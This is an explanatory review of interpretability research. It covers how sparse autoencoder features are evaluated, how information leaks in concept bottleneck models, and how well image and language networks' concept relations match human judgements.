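The SAEs explained 89–99% of the variation in the activations, but their average scores were only 0.02 to 0.43. This score did not correlate strongly with any other measure, and neither did the monosemanticity score, which measures whether a feature responds to similar images. A researcher could therefore rank the same SAEs differently by choosing another measure.

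The captions may have caused some of the low scores. The experimenters asked for descriptions of the texture, shape and colour in each small square, which would suit a feature for water better than one for Brazil. But the captions carried useful information, because shuffling them reduced the score to about zero in the setting they tested.

In the user study, 16 people tried to explain two features and predict where they would be active. Most people identified them as "branches" and "water", as the language model had, but they found prediction harder. Their average scores were 0.51 and 0.63, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for the language model. Across the 14 photographs suitable for comparison, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.62. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87, so the true agreement could be anything from weak to very strong.

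The study gives some support for using a language model in place of people on features like these. It can't show how many SAE features people would recognise, because it tested only two, both with simple names.

### Known concepts and unknown ones

A practical test of SAE features is whether they help people do something better than simpler methods would. They often do poorly on this test for concepts that people can already name. Klotz and colleagues' probes found attributes better than SAE features did, and *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which simpler methods often steered language models better.

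SAEs look better when compared with a model's individual neurons. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, tested two language models on five datasets and found that SAE features separated concepts more clearly than neurons did. Turning a feature down without switching it off also gave more precise control over a concept. SAEs therefore seem to improve on neurons, as they were designed to, but not to match a direction that researchers fitted to a particular concept.

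Hoang and colleagues studied why steering is unreliable. They took SAEs with about 65,000 features for Gemma-2-2B, removed the same feature in many prompts, and recorded how the scores of possible next words changed. Very few features had a consistent effect. For features involved in facts, such as which country a city is in, the effects more often followed a pattern, but the pattern usually had several directions.

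The effects varied most for features involved in following instructions within the prompt. In one task, the model had to find where a phrase appeared earlier and copy the word that came after it. A feature that helps with this should favour "enlarged" in one prompt and a different word in the next, so it has no fixed effect on the output even if it works perfectly. Any method that assigns a concept one constant effect on the output would miss such a feature, whether or not it uses SAEs. In Anthropic's experiments, the effect of a concept also depended on the task.

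In an earlier position paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025), Peng and colleagues attribute the disappointing results to using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for the wrong kind of task. When someone wants to detect or steer a known concept, the concept is an input to the method, and people can supply examples of it. SAEs suit searches where the concept is the output, such as finding out what biases a model or predicts an illness, because they don't need a list of concepts to begin with.

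This division of labour is sensible, and it makes some of the failures less serious. A researcher looking for hidden biases doesn't need every seed to produce the same dictionary, as long as one dictionary reveals a bias that further tests confirm. For example, if a feature suggests that a medical model relies on the type of scanner that produced an image, the researcher can collect images from different scanners, train a probe or edit the images, and see whether the prediction changes.

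The argument is less helpful to someone who needs a complete inventory of a model's concepts. SAEs recover rare features least reliably, and a harmful concept may well be rare. If it doesn't appear in the dictionary, the SAE may have missed it.

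## Do built-in concepts keep the meaning of their labels?

A sparse autoencoder may miss some of a model's concepts, but a concept bottleneck model (CBM) has a named slot for each concept on its list. The training labels usually mark a concept only as present or absent, while its slot holds a score between 0 and 1. During training, the model can learn to use the values in between to store other information.

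Suppose two species of seabird both have white wings, and a CBM scores "white wing" at 0.55 for the first and 0.95 for the second. A person would read both scores as "present", but the label predictor receives two different numbers. If its logit for the second species is 10 × score − 7.5, the scores give −2 and 2, or probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88. The model can therefore distinguish the species by their "white wing" scores, although their wings are the same colour.

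Leakage occurs when a predicted concept carries information that its true value would not, and joint training can encourage it. For example, a score for a wing feature shows leakage if it depends on the species even when the wings are equally visible. An intermediate score isn't always leakage, since 0.55 may be appropriate when a wing is half hidden.

Leakage can cause an accurate intervention to turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. A birdwatcher looking at a photograph of the first species might confirm that the wing is white and enter a score of 1. The logit then rises from −2 to 2.5, which raises the probability of the wrong species from 0.12 to 0.92.

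### Measuring leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) traces the problem to two 2021 papers. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which mark the parts of a picture that affect a score, to show that an accurate concept score may depend on more than the concept. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that continuous scores can give the label predictor information about other concepts or the label.

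Havasi and colleagues (2022) tried replacing continuous scores with discrete ones. In the seabird example, rounding both scores to 1 would remove the difference between the species. But Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, point out that rounding doesn't fully solve the problem. If a model has learned a fixed pattern of zeros and ones for each species, the pattern identifies the species even when the photograph doesn't show all the concepts.

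Researchers now distinguish two forms of leakage. They measure both by comparing amounts of *mutual information*, I(A; B), which is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B.

- **Concept-task leakage** occurs when a predicted concept tells more about the label than its true value does: I(predicted concept; label) > I(true concept; label). If the two seabirds are equally common, the true value of "white wing" is always 1 and gives no information about the species. The score identifies the species, which is worth one bit.
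- **Inter-concept leakage** occurs when a predicted concept tells more about another concept than its true value does. If only the second species has a hooked bill, a "white wing" score of 0.95 also reveals the shape of the bill.

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) measured both in four kinds of model. The models sorted pictures of invented robots into two types. The experimenters had written the rule that defined the types, so they knew the true value of every concept and how it affected the label.

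| Model | How it works | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model (CBM) | One score per concept | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model (CEM) | A learned list of numbers per concept | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic CBM (ProbCBM) | A probability distribution per concept | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based CBM (ECBM) | Concepts and label learned together | 0.002 | 0.000 |

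A score of zero would mean no leakage, but the ECBM's near-zero scores are misleading. Before any intervention, the ECBM predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so it can do this without encoding extra information in them. The other three figures come from one training run of each model, so the small difference between the CEM and the ProbCBM may be due to chance.

### Feeding a model its own answers

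Information leaked into the concept scores may not affect the model's output. To test whether it does, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced some of each model's concept scores with the model's own yes-or-no answers. For example, a score of 0.55 for "white wing" became "present". This doesn't change whether any concept counts as present, so a model that uses only the named concepts should be about as accurate as before.

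The experimenters repeated this with the true concept values. They tried concept lists from several sources, and the table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, on the robots they intervened on:

| Source of the concepts and their labels | Model's own answers | True values |
|---|---|---|
| The experimenters' rule | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| Concepts listed from a sample of robots | 0.0 | +27.7 |
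| The same list, labelled by CLIP | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Concepts written by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | −5.2 | −5.2 |

The first two rows are for an ordinary CBM. Its scores leaked slightly in the earlier measurement, but replacing them with plain answers did not hurt its performance, probably because the experimenters had trained its label predictor on true concept values. The last three rows are for label-free CBMs, which are trained without human concept labels. These models performed worse when their concepts were corrected, and most or all of the drop also occurred when the experimenters fed the models their own answers.

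Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that these models rely on leakage. The size of the drop may also depend on their intervention, which replaced a label-free score with a very low or very high one from its usual range. Several extreme scores together could be unlike the inputs the label predictor was trained on.

The same thing happened with real photographs of 25 bird species. A CBM with human labels improved from 39.6% to 70.6% after the experimenters corrected every concept, while a label-free CBM started much higher but fell from 84.8% to 44.5%. Each result comes from a single training run.

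### Where accuracy on birds comes from

The usual test for CBMs is CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. An annotator marked 312 attributes in each photograph. Koh and colleagues reduced these to 112 concepts and used a majority vote to give every photograph of a species the same labels. A photograph that shows only a bird's head can therefore have a label for leg colour.

Saralajew and colleagues found that these shared labels agree with the original annotations about 82% of the time, but the CBM they trained matched the shared labels 94.8% of the time. They argue that a model can get far above 82% only by recognising the species and predicting its typical concepts. This claim is slightly too strong, because some of the disagreements are annotators' mistakes, and a model could get those cases right by detecting the concepts in the image. But a model that recognises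 the species could score 100% on the shared labels without detecting any of the concepts.

The concepts also seem to contain too little information to explain how well CBMs identify the species. When Saralajew and colleagues gave classifiers only the original annotations, the best one identified the species 37.5% of the time. Their CBM reached 72.6% and their CEM 76.9%. The annotations are noisy and miss gradations that a network can detect, so a model could exceed 37.5% while using the concepts only as labeled, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

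Some of the concept embedding model's (CEM's) accuracy comes from information that bypasses its concept scores. A simple classifier that saw only those scores identified 69.7% of species, about seven percentage points fewer than the CEM itself. When the experimenters trained on the original annotations instead, the gap grew to 15 points. The missing information was in the CEM's embeddings, which are longer lists of numbers that it passes to its label predictor and that users don't see.

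Most of the rest is in the scores themselves. To find out how it gets there, the experimenters limited how much of the photograph each part of the network could see. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the species from the concept scores:

| What each feature can see | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the photograph | 95.8% | 72.1% |
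| A patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| A patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| A patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

With 33-pixel patches, the scores identify species about as well as the annotations do. Saralajew and colleagues take this as evidence that much of the extra information comes from the rest of the picture. But some of the fall in species accuracy must have another cause, because the networks with small patches were also worse at recognising the concepts. Training the 33-pixel networks jointly on concepts and species raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but cut concept accuracy from 90% to 71%.

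Small patches also let the experimenters see which part of a photograph produced a score. The strongest patch was near the right place 80% of the time for concepts about the head, but only 18% of the time for concepts about the body. The network often predicted concepts about the body, wings and tail from the head, which is a good guide to the species. Training on the original annotations raised the figure for the body to 46%, but the figure for the tail was still only 8%. Restricting the network to small patches therefore doesn't make a concept mean what its label says if recognising the species helps predict the label.

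In another test, Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to. On a scale from 0 to 1, the CEM's score for the concept fell by only 0.034 on average, and blurring a random area had half that effect. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, and someone watching the concept scores would have seen little reason for the change.

### Concepts named after nothing

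Leakage can be so severe that a model's accuracy hardly depends on what its concepts are named. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) built CBMs whose concepts were random strings such as "yeoxs", or terms from Roman law. These models still correctly identified over 85% of the pictures in ImageNet100, a dataset with 100 classes of everyday objects and animals.

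This is possible because many recent CBMs compute both the concept scores and the label scores as weighted sums. Suppose that a photograph has the activation (a, b), and that the best score for "gull" is 3a + b. If "hooked bill" is a and "white wing" is b, the label predictor can give them weights of 3 and 1. Now replace them with two meaningless concepts:

yeoxs = a + b

mdacdbud = a − b

If the concept layer outputs a + b and a − b, a label predictor that gives them weights of 2 and 1 computes 2(a + b) + (a − b) = 3a + b. Each photograph therefore gets the same score as it would if the predictor used a and b directly, with weights of 3 and 1. Two weighted sums in a row always amount to a single weighted sum. The label predictor can undo whatever the concept layer did, as long as there are enough different concepts to preserve the useful parts of the activation.

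One of the three repairs Tapli and colleagues propose is to put a non-linear step, which replaces negative numbers with zero, inside the part of the model that computes the concepts, so that the whole calculation no longer reduces to a single weighted sum. They say this forces predictions to "genuinely pass through the concept space", but it doesn't stop leakage, because the "white wing" score could differ between species however the model computes it.

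Another repair is to check the list of concepts before training. A network that handles both images and text measures how well each concept fits each picture, and the method converts the results into shares that add up to 1. It then calculates their *entropy*, which is low when a few concepts stand out. With four concepts, equal shares of 0.25 have an entropy of 1.39, while shares of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.59. This check can expose a useless list, but it can't show whether a good concept will keep its meaning.

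The last repair is meant to close the accuracy gap between CBMs and ordinary classifiers. Tapli and colleagues train the label predictor to imitate a classifier that works directly from the image activations. The label predictor has to do this using the concept scores, so the training risks encouraging it to use any extra information those scores contain.

### Is leakage a fault?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake because a list of concepts for a real task is nearly always incomplete. For example, a model that has to recognise reptiles but has no concept for scales can't do well unless the missing information reaches the label predictor another way.

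He prefers *benign leakage*, which must meet two conditions. *Sufficiency* means that the model's extra information includes everything in the image that is relevant to the label but missing from the named concepts. *Localisation* means that the information a named concept carries about the label stays in the part of the model that a person changes when correcting that concept.

His main example is a *hybrid* CBM, which has unnamed slots alongside the named concepts. He trained it on CUB with only 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed slots, and added a loss that penalizes mistakes that remain when all the named concepts are set to their true values. The hybrid identified 73.3% of species, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained CBM with the same 22 concepts and no unnamed slots. It also improved when he corrected its concepts.

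The two models recognised the named concepts almost equally well, with ROC-AUC scores of 93.7 and 93.9 out of 100. But ROC-AUC depends only on whether photographs with a concept tend to score higher than photographs without it. The "white wing" scores of 0.55 and 0.95 would give a perfect ROC-AUC if every bird without white wings scored below 0.55. The hybrid model can therefore detect its concepts, but their scores may still contain leakage.

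Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights that each model's label predictor used for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same in both models, about as many as for two CBMs that differed only in their random starting points. Without the extra loss, only 2.0 were the same. This is good evidence that training can make a hybrid model use its main concepts much as an ordinary CBM does. But the comparison covered only the largest weights, and the hundreds of smaller weights on unnamed slots could still together determine many predictions.

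Espinosa Zarlenga finds it unclear in what sense a leaky model is less interpretable, since researchers have no agreed measure of interpretability. This is a fair complaint about some of the literature, but the birdwatcher in the seabird example doesn't need a general definition to know that something is wrong when confirming a white wing changes the predicted species. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can make interventions fail, particularly on unfamiliar data. Saralajew and colleagues, who accept that some leakage may be harmless, want researchers to find out where the additional accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

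### How a correct answer can make the output worse

Espinosa Zarlenga noted that benign leakage doesn't guarantee useful interventions, because the result also depends on the label predictor. He later co-wrote *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which proves how harmful interventions can be.

The proof uses a model with one named concept and a residual for extra information. Here the named concept is "white wing", and "webbed feet" is not named. The correct output is white wing + 3 × webbed feet, where each concept is 0 or 1. The residual stores 1 if "webbed feet" differs from the *predicted* value of "white wing" and 0 if they match, rather than storing "webbed feet" directly.

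1. A bird has white wings and webbed feet, so the correct output is 1 + 3 × 1 = 4.
2. The concept predictor makes a mistake and gives "white wing" a 0.
3. The value of "webbed feet" is 1, which differs from 0, so the residual is 1.
4. The label predictor works backwards. "White wing" is 0 and the residual means "different", so it concludes that "webbed feet" is 1. Its output is 0 + 3 × 1 = 3, which is too low by 1.
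5. A birdwatcher corrects "white wing" to 1. The residual stays at 1, because nobody recalculates it.
6. The label predictor again looks for a value that differs from "white wing". Since "white wing" is now 1, it concludes that "webbed feet" is 0. Its output is 1 + 3 × 0 = 1, which is too low by 3.

The correction made the prediction worse because the label predictor needed the wrong value of "white wing" to read the residual. If the concept predictor is wrong about 10% of birds, correcting them all raises the average squared error from 0.1 to 0.9. Replacing the 3 with a larger number can make the error arbitrarily large. Yet the model satisfies localisation exactly, and it nearly satisfies sufficiency if the concept predictor rarely makes mistakes. The proof shows that the two conditions allow such a code, but it gives no reason to think real networks use one.

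Correcting only some of the concepts can also make a prediction worse in a model without a residual. Suppose that a label predictor adds 3 to a species' score for a red throat and subtracts 3 for a red breast. In evening light, the model detects both on a bird that has neither, and the two errors cancel out. If a person then corrects only "red breast", the score is 3 too high until they also correct "red throat".

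Partial corrections matter because few people will check 50 concepts for every photograph. Verghese and colleagues trained hybrid CBMs on CUB with 80 lists of 50 concepts, then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. They called an order harmful if the average loss at any point before the last correction was higher than with no corrections.

Training with the loss that Espinosa Zarlenga recommends made full correction slightly helpful on average, but 91.2% of the correction orders were still harmful. Verghese and colleagues then added a *monotonic* loss, which penalises any increase in the model's error after one more correction during training. This reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. Correction tended to do more harm when the list of concepts was less complete.

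These percentages overstate the problem, because a single bad point among dozens is enough to count an order as harmful. The largest increase in loss averaged only 0.0054 without the monotonic loss and 0.0004 with it. But the loss is averaged over many photographs, so a correction that helps on average can still harm individual cases.

The robot experiments show this more clearly. With a full set of concepts, the ECBM was right 87.3% of the time before any corrections. Correcting at most one concept per robot reduced this to 85.0%, and correcting up to three gave 85.4%. Only correcting all of them helped, raising accuracy to 91.0%. Once someone corrects one concept, the ECBM starts to predict from its concepts, including those that are still wrong.

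### Showing what a concept responds to

Another approach is to let people see the evidence for a concept. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, base each concept on a set of *prototypes*, which are example pieces of images. The model handles a new photograph in four steps:

1. A separate network cuts the photograph into parts, for example a wing and a head.
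2. The model compares each part with its prototypes and selects the most similar one.
3. The part takes on the concepts listed for that prototype, such as "white" and "wing".
4. The label predictor computes the species from the concepts of all the parts, using only "present" or "absent" for each.

People can look at a table that shows every prototype next to its concepts. If "white wing" appears beside a picture of a white head, they can correct the entry or delete the prototype. Either change affects how the model treats all later photographs, unlike an ordinary intervention.

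Colamonaco and colleagues also make sure the picture in the table accurately represents the prototype. The model computes each prototype's internal representation from its picture, so the prototype can't contain information that the picture lacks. Halfway through training, they replace every prototype with the most similar piece of a real training image, so people don't have to interpret a blurry reconstruction.

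They report accuracy similar to leading CBMs, and better interventions. The design guarantees that a part's concepts depend only on that part. But a prototype's picture doesn't show which of its properties matter. A new photograph might match a prototype of a white wing because of the wing's colour, its shape or the sky behind it.

The guarantee is also less useful when the parts are large. Saralajew and colleagues point out that on CUB, the prototype model treats the whole photograph as one part, so a prototype can be a picture of an entire gull with a list of concepts typical of gulls. The model could recognise the species first and infer the concepts from it, which is the problem that the prototypes are meant to expose.

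### Models with unnamed concepts or a residual

Steerling-8B gets some of its accuracy from unnamed concepts and a residual. Leaving them out could also push the information they carry into the named concepts, so the unnamed concepts may help the named ones keep their meaning.

Unnamed parts also make interventions riskier, because correcting a named concept leaves them unchanged. Builders can reduce this risk by training the model on true concept values and on partial corrections. Guide Labs phased out the labelled concepts during Steerling-8B's training, so the model was trained less on correct values than Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid CBM.

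Measuring what share of the output comes from named concepts doesn't help much either. In the seabird example, that share is 100%, because the score for "white wing" is the only input that affects the choice of species. Detecting the leakage would require replacing the 0.55 and the 0.95 with a plain "present" and checking whether the model could still tell the birds apart.

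## Do networks relate concepts to one another as people do?

A network could detect lizards, dogs and ferns as reliably as a person and still treat lizards as more like ferns than like dogs. Someone who checked each concept separately wouldn't notice this. This section mostly covers similarity and membership relations, such as lizards and dogs both being animals. The builders of a relational bottleneck write relations into the network, but nobody does that here, so researchers have to infer the relations from the network's activations or mistakes.

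### The odd one out

Psychologists often measure similarity by showing people three objects and asking which one doesn't belong. If the objects are a fern, a lizard and a dog, and most people pick the fern, they see the lizard and the dog as more alike than either is to the fern. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) gave image networks the same task, using the similarities between their activations to determine their answers.

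Suppose that a layer has two units, one for animals and one for green, leafy textures. A lizard produces the activation (1, 2), a dog (2, 0) and a fern (0, 2). Multiplying two activations entry by entry and adding the results measures their similarity:

- lizard and fern: 1 × 0 + 2 × 2 = 4
- lizard and dog: 1 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 2
- dog and fern: 2 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 0

The network's odd one out is the item outside the most similar pair, which here is the dog. If an experimenter halves the second number in every activation, the similarities become 1, 2 and 0, and the odd one out becomes the fern. The activations encoded both concepts before the change, but texture had too much weight in the similarities.

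The 2022 paper found that fitting a linear transformation of this kind to human answers made networks agree substantially better with people. The improvement carried over to pictures not used in the fitting and to two other collections of human judgements.

### Retraining vision models on human judgements

A transformation added at the end leaves the network itself as it was. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, went further and retrained the networks:

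1. They chose one large image network as a "teacher" and fitted a linear transformation to its activations, using human answers about THINGS, a collection of 1,854 objects. The teacher also learned how uncertain people were about each answer.
2. They ran the teacher on the much larger ImageNet collection and grouped its photographs into clusters. They then drew sets of three, with two photographs from one cluster and one from another.
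3. They turned the teacher's similarities into probabilities. Similarities of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become e²/(e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 0.67, then 0.24 and 0.09.
4. They retrained other image networks to produce the same probabilities, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights.

The teacher matched 61.7% of the human answers in the THINGS test. Guessing would match 33.3%, and disagreement among people puts the ceiling at about 66.7%.

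To test the retrained networks, the experimenters collected new answers from 473 people at three levels. Coarse questions used objects from very different categories, while fine ones used objects from the same category. Boundary questions tested where one category ends and another begins. The table gives the range across networks:

| Level | Before retraining | After retraining | Agreement between people |
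|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The networks can score higher than people do when compared with one another, because the test compares each network's answer with the majority answer. If four of five people pick the fern and one picks the dog, a network that picks the fern scores 100%, but only 80% of the people match the majority of the other four.

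Before retraining, the networks did worst on coarse questions. One network trained to name the category in a photograph scored 36% on them, barely better than guessing, although such networks came close to the level of human agreement on questions about category boundaries. Training a network to name categories rewards it for separating lizards from ferns, but not for placing lizards near dogs. This network placed lizards close to some plants and fruits that shared their texture, colour or background. After retraining, it placed lizards closer to other animals.

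Coarse answers probably improved most because Muttenthaler and colleagues built each training example from two photographs in one cluster and one in another, which mainly teaches a network about broad groups. The improvement did extend beyond the original human data, since the three-level test was new. When a retrained network and an unaligned one disagreed, every participant agreed with the retrained network more often.

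After retraining, the networks also tended to be more uncertain about coarse questions that took people longer to answer. The correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to between 0.48 and 0.51. Two of Google's multimodal models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as the better image networks had before retraining, so learning from language as well as pictures hadn't solved the problem.

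Retraining improved performance on ordinary tasks too. When networks classified photographs after seeing one labelled example of each class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. On photographs chosen because they mislead image networks, it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Muttenthaler and colleagues caution that their method ignores context, which can change how people group things. Someone thinking about gardens, for example, might group a lizard with a fern. The method also learns an average human view, although people and cultures differ.

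### Comparing mistakes with a human hierarchy

Similarities between activations show which concepts a network places close together, but not whether this affects its answers. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2024) instead compares the confusions in a model's answers with a human-written hierarchy of concepts, assuming that a model confuses concepts it treats as similar.

The method takes the probability that a model gives to each possible answer and adds these up through the hierarchy. The probability of "flower", for example, is the sum of those for poppies, roses, tulips, orchids and sunflowers. It then measures the spread of the probabilities by their entropy at each level. Three pictures, similar to examples in the paper, might give the following results:

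| Model's probabilities | One level up | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Oak 0.6, maple 0.2, willow 0.2 | Trees 1.0 | 0.95 → 0 |
| Shark 0.6, whale 0.2, dolphin 0.2 | Fish 0.6, aquatic mammals 0.4 | 0.95 → 0.67 |
| Elephant 0.6, mushroom 0.2, rocket 0.2 | Three different groups | 0.95 → 0.95 |

The model is equally unsure about all three pictures at the most specific level. For the first picture, its guesses are different kinds of tree, while for the last they are things that people would never group together. Boggust and colleagues distinguish these cases by how much the entropy falls when the guesses are grouped into broader categories, a measure they call *abstraction match*.

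One test used an image network that correctly classified about 67.7% of small photographs from 100 classes. In nearly half of its decisions, the network settled on a single class or a single group of classes, but it did so in only 18% of its mistakes. About half of its mistakes involved four or more unrelated concepts. The network did better with pictures of people. Grouping "baby", "boy", "girl", "man" and "woman" under "people" removed 74% of its uncertainty about those pictures.

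Some of the poor matches were due to the hierarchy itself. Its designers gave every group exactly five classes, so they had to divide vehicles into two arbitrary groups. The hierarchy also separates sharks from whales for biological reasons that are hard to see in a photograph 32 pixels wide. A network that groups them by shape departs from zoological classification, but its grouping might match a child's.

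In another case study, three researchers who test language models examined older models such as BERT and GPT-2. When asked for a composer's profession, a model spread its probability over "photographer", "magician" and other kinds of artist. An ordinary test would mark the answer wrong, but the hierarchy showed that the model had found the right general category. The researchers also found that a model often confused "lawyer" with "painter", and suspected that its training text was the cause.

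On the broader score for occupations, BERT-large gave a correct answer, at any level of detail, a higher probability than every incorrect occupation only about 1% of the time. Even a model that relates concepts sensibly could easily fail this test, because it compares the most probable correct word with the most probable word from a far larger set of wrong ones.

The remaining study examined the labels in a medical dataset instead of a model. Four experts compared the diagnosis codes in hospital records with the official hierarchy of diseases and found too many vague "unspecified" codes. A model trained on these records could learn to overuse them too. The official hierarchy later changed to encourage more specific codes.

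These seven experts found the method useful, but Boggust and colleagues didn't compare it with any other tool. The method also has little information to use when a model is confident. If the model gives "oak" a probability of 0.99, the probabilities it gives other labels may be too small to show how it relates oaks to anything else.

### Hierarchies among SAE features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces an unordered list of features. Absorption disrupts even the simplest relation between them, since a "dog" feature may be off when a "dog in snow" feature is on. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) tests whether researchers can still arrange the features from general to specific.

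They trained six types of SAE on activations from three networks that process images. For five of the types, they linked a general "parent" feature to a specific "child" if the parent was on in at least 90% of the cases where the child was on, giving more weight to cases where the child was strong. They then checked several properties that a good hierarchy should have:

- The child is more specific than the parent, which they measured by how similar the pictures that activate each feature are.
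- Children of the same parent resemble one another.
- When the parent is on, at least one of its children is usually on too.
- When both are on, the parent is usually at least as strong as the child, and the two rise and fall together.

In CLIP, the network trained on pictures and captions, about a third of the 6,144 features in a standard SAE fitted into such a hierarchy. Child features were usually more specific than their parents, and features with the same parent were similar. Most of the hierarchies had only two levels, except in an SAE trained to rebuild activations using several numbers of active features, where about 1,150 features were at the third level or below.

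Activation strength was a problem in every type. Suppose a blurred picture of a bird activates the "bird" feature at 1.0, while a clear photograph of a rooster activates "rooster" at 0.9 and "bird" at only 0.3. Someone reading the "bird" feature would conclude that the blurred picture shows a bird more clearly. Grandien and colleagues call this *soft absorption*, because the specific feature weakens the general one without switching it off.

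One type of SAE had a hierarchy set in advance, with 361 parent features and 16 children for each. Parents and children switched on together as designed, but the children were almost never more specific than their parents, and many had no recognisable meaning.

Some of the learned groups look sensible. One "birds" feature covered several kinds of bird, with chickens divided further into roosters, hens and eggs. It also covered angels, presumably because of their wings. A "pool" feature covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, which have little in common apart from an English word. That link comes from human language, but people wouldn't normally use it to sort pictures.

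The scores measure similarity with the network's own activations, so they don't show how often people would accept the links. When Grandien and colleagues tested the scores on ImageNet's human-made hierarchy, the child scored as more specific than its parent in 94% of links. The measure of specificity therefore seems sound, but high scores for a learned hierarchy don't mean that it matches a human one.

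Evidence about language models' features is more anecdotal. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for comparing features in Gemma-2-2B with human categories. Features for food and electronic devices were mixed together in early layers and more separate in later ones. But a search for "fox" led to features about Fox News, which lay next to a feature for "wolf".

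### Categories and their typical members

People sort things into categories and judge some members to be better examples than others. They consider an orange a more typical fruit than a squash, for instance. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested both abilities in more than 40 language models, using 1,049 items in 34 categories from psychology experiments of the 1970s.

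To test categories, they used k-means, a standard clustering method, to group items with similar activations. They compared these groups with the human categories on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means a perfect match. The models' input embeddings averaged about 0.45, and the best layers averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, with only 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, as good as or better than models a hundred times larger.

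Agreement on which members of a category are typical was much weaker. For most models, the correlation with human ratings was below 0.2. So a model could group oranges and squashes with other fruit without placing oranges closer to the centre of the category than squashes.

Shani and colleagues suggest that language models compress meaning more aggressively than people do. They score a set of categories by adding two quantities: how much information it takes to say which category an item belongs to, and how widely the items in each category are spread out in embedding space. The models' groups score better than human categories. But the models' groups come from k-means, which chooses groups to keep that spread small, so they have a built-in advantage. The low typicality scores are better evidence of a difference between models and people, although they come from input embeddings, which represent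 a word before the model has used any context.

Giving the model more context produces a better match. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave LLaMA3-70B a few descriptions with the words they defined, followed by a new description. For "Earth's natural satellite", the model should answer "moon". With 24 examples it found the exact word 89% of the time. The experimenters then took the activations that the model formed from the descriptions and compared them with human judgements:

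| Test | LLaMA3-70B | Older word embeddings (FastText) |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning objects to broad categories | 90.6% | 77.9% |
| Picking the odd one out in THINGS | 52.4% | 43.5% |

The language model did very well on broad categories. On the odd-one-out task, its accuracy was a little over halfway from chance to the human ceiling of 67.7%, while the image-trained teacher got about 85% of the way on its own test. People had answered from pictures, and the language model did worst when their choices depended on colour or texture. It may be hard to learn from text alone that two objects are the same shade of brown.

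Xu and colleagues also tested finer distinctions, such as how fast different animals are. The correlation between the model's activations and human ratings was above 0.5 for 48 of 52 combinations of a category and a property, and the median was 0.82. These results don't necessarily contradict the low typicality scores, because how fast a cheetah is and how typical an animal it is are separate questions. The two studies also extracted activations in different ways, so neither result settles how well language models capture detail in general.

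The relations were fairly stable. Similarities between concepts after one example had a correlation of 0.80 with those after 120 examples, and after 24 examples the correlation was 0.97. Models whose relations resembled LLaMA3-70B's also tended to do better on other language tasks. But larger models tend both to resemble it more and to do better on those tasks, so the correlation doesn't show that having such relations improves performance. Agreement between models also doesn't show that they agree with people, and the same is true of the features shared across image networks.

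Even if a language model has human-like relations between concepts, Xu and colleagues point out that it doesn't necessarily draw on them when it writes ordinary text. Their prompts asked the model to turn a description into a concept, which it may rarely do as directly when writing other text.

### A separate layer for concepts

Another approach gives a network a dedicated place for concepts, but the network learns how they relate. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe such a network, called CATS Net, in *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication*. One part represents a concept as a list of 20 numbers, which adjust another part that processes the picture. With the list for "apple", the network detects whether a picture shows an apple, and changing the list changes what it detects.

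The separate layer let the experimenters pass concepts between networks. They trained one network on 100 categories and another on 99 of them, then learned a translation between the two networks' lists of numbers. When given a translation of the concept it was missing, the second network answered correctly 73% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The translation could work only because the two networks had arranged their concepts in partly similar ways.

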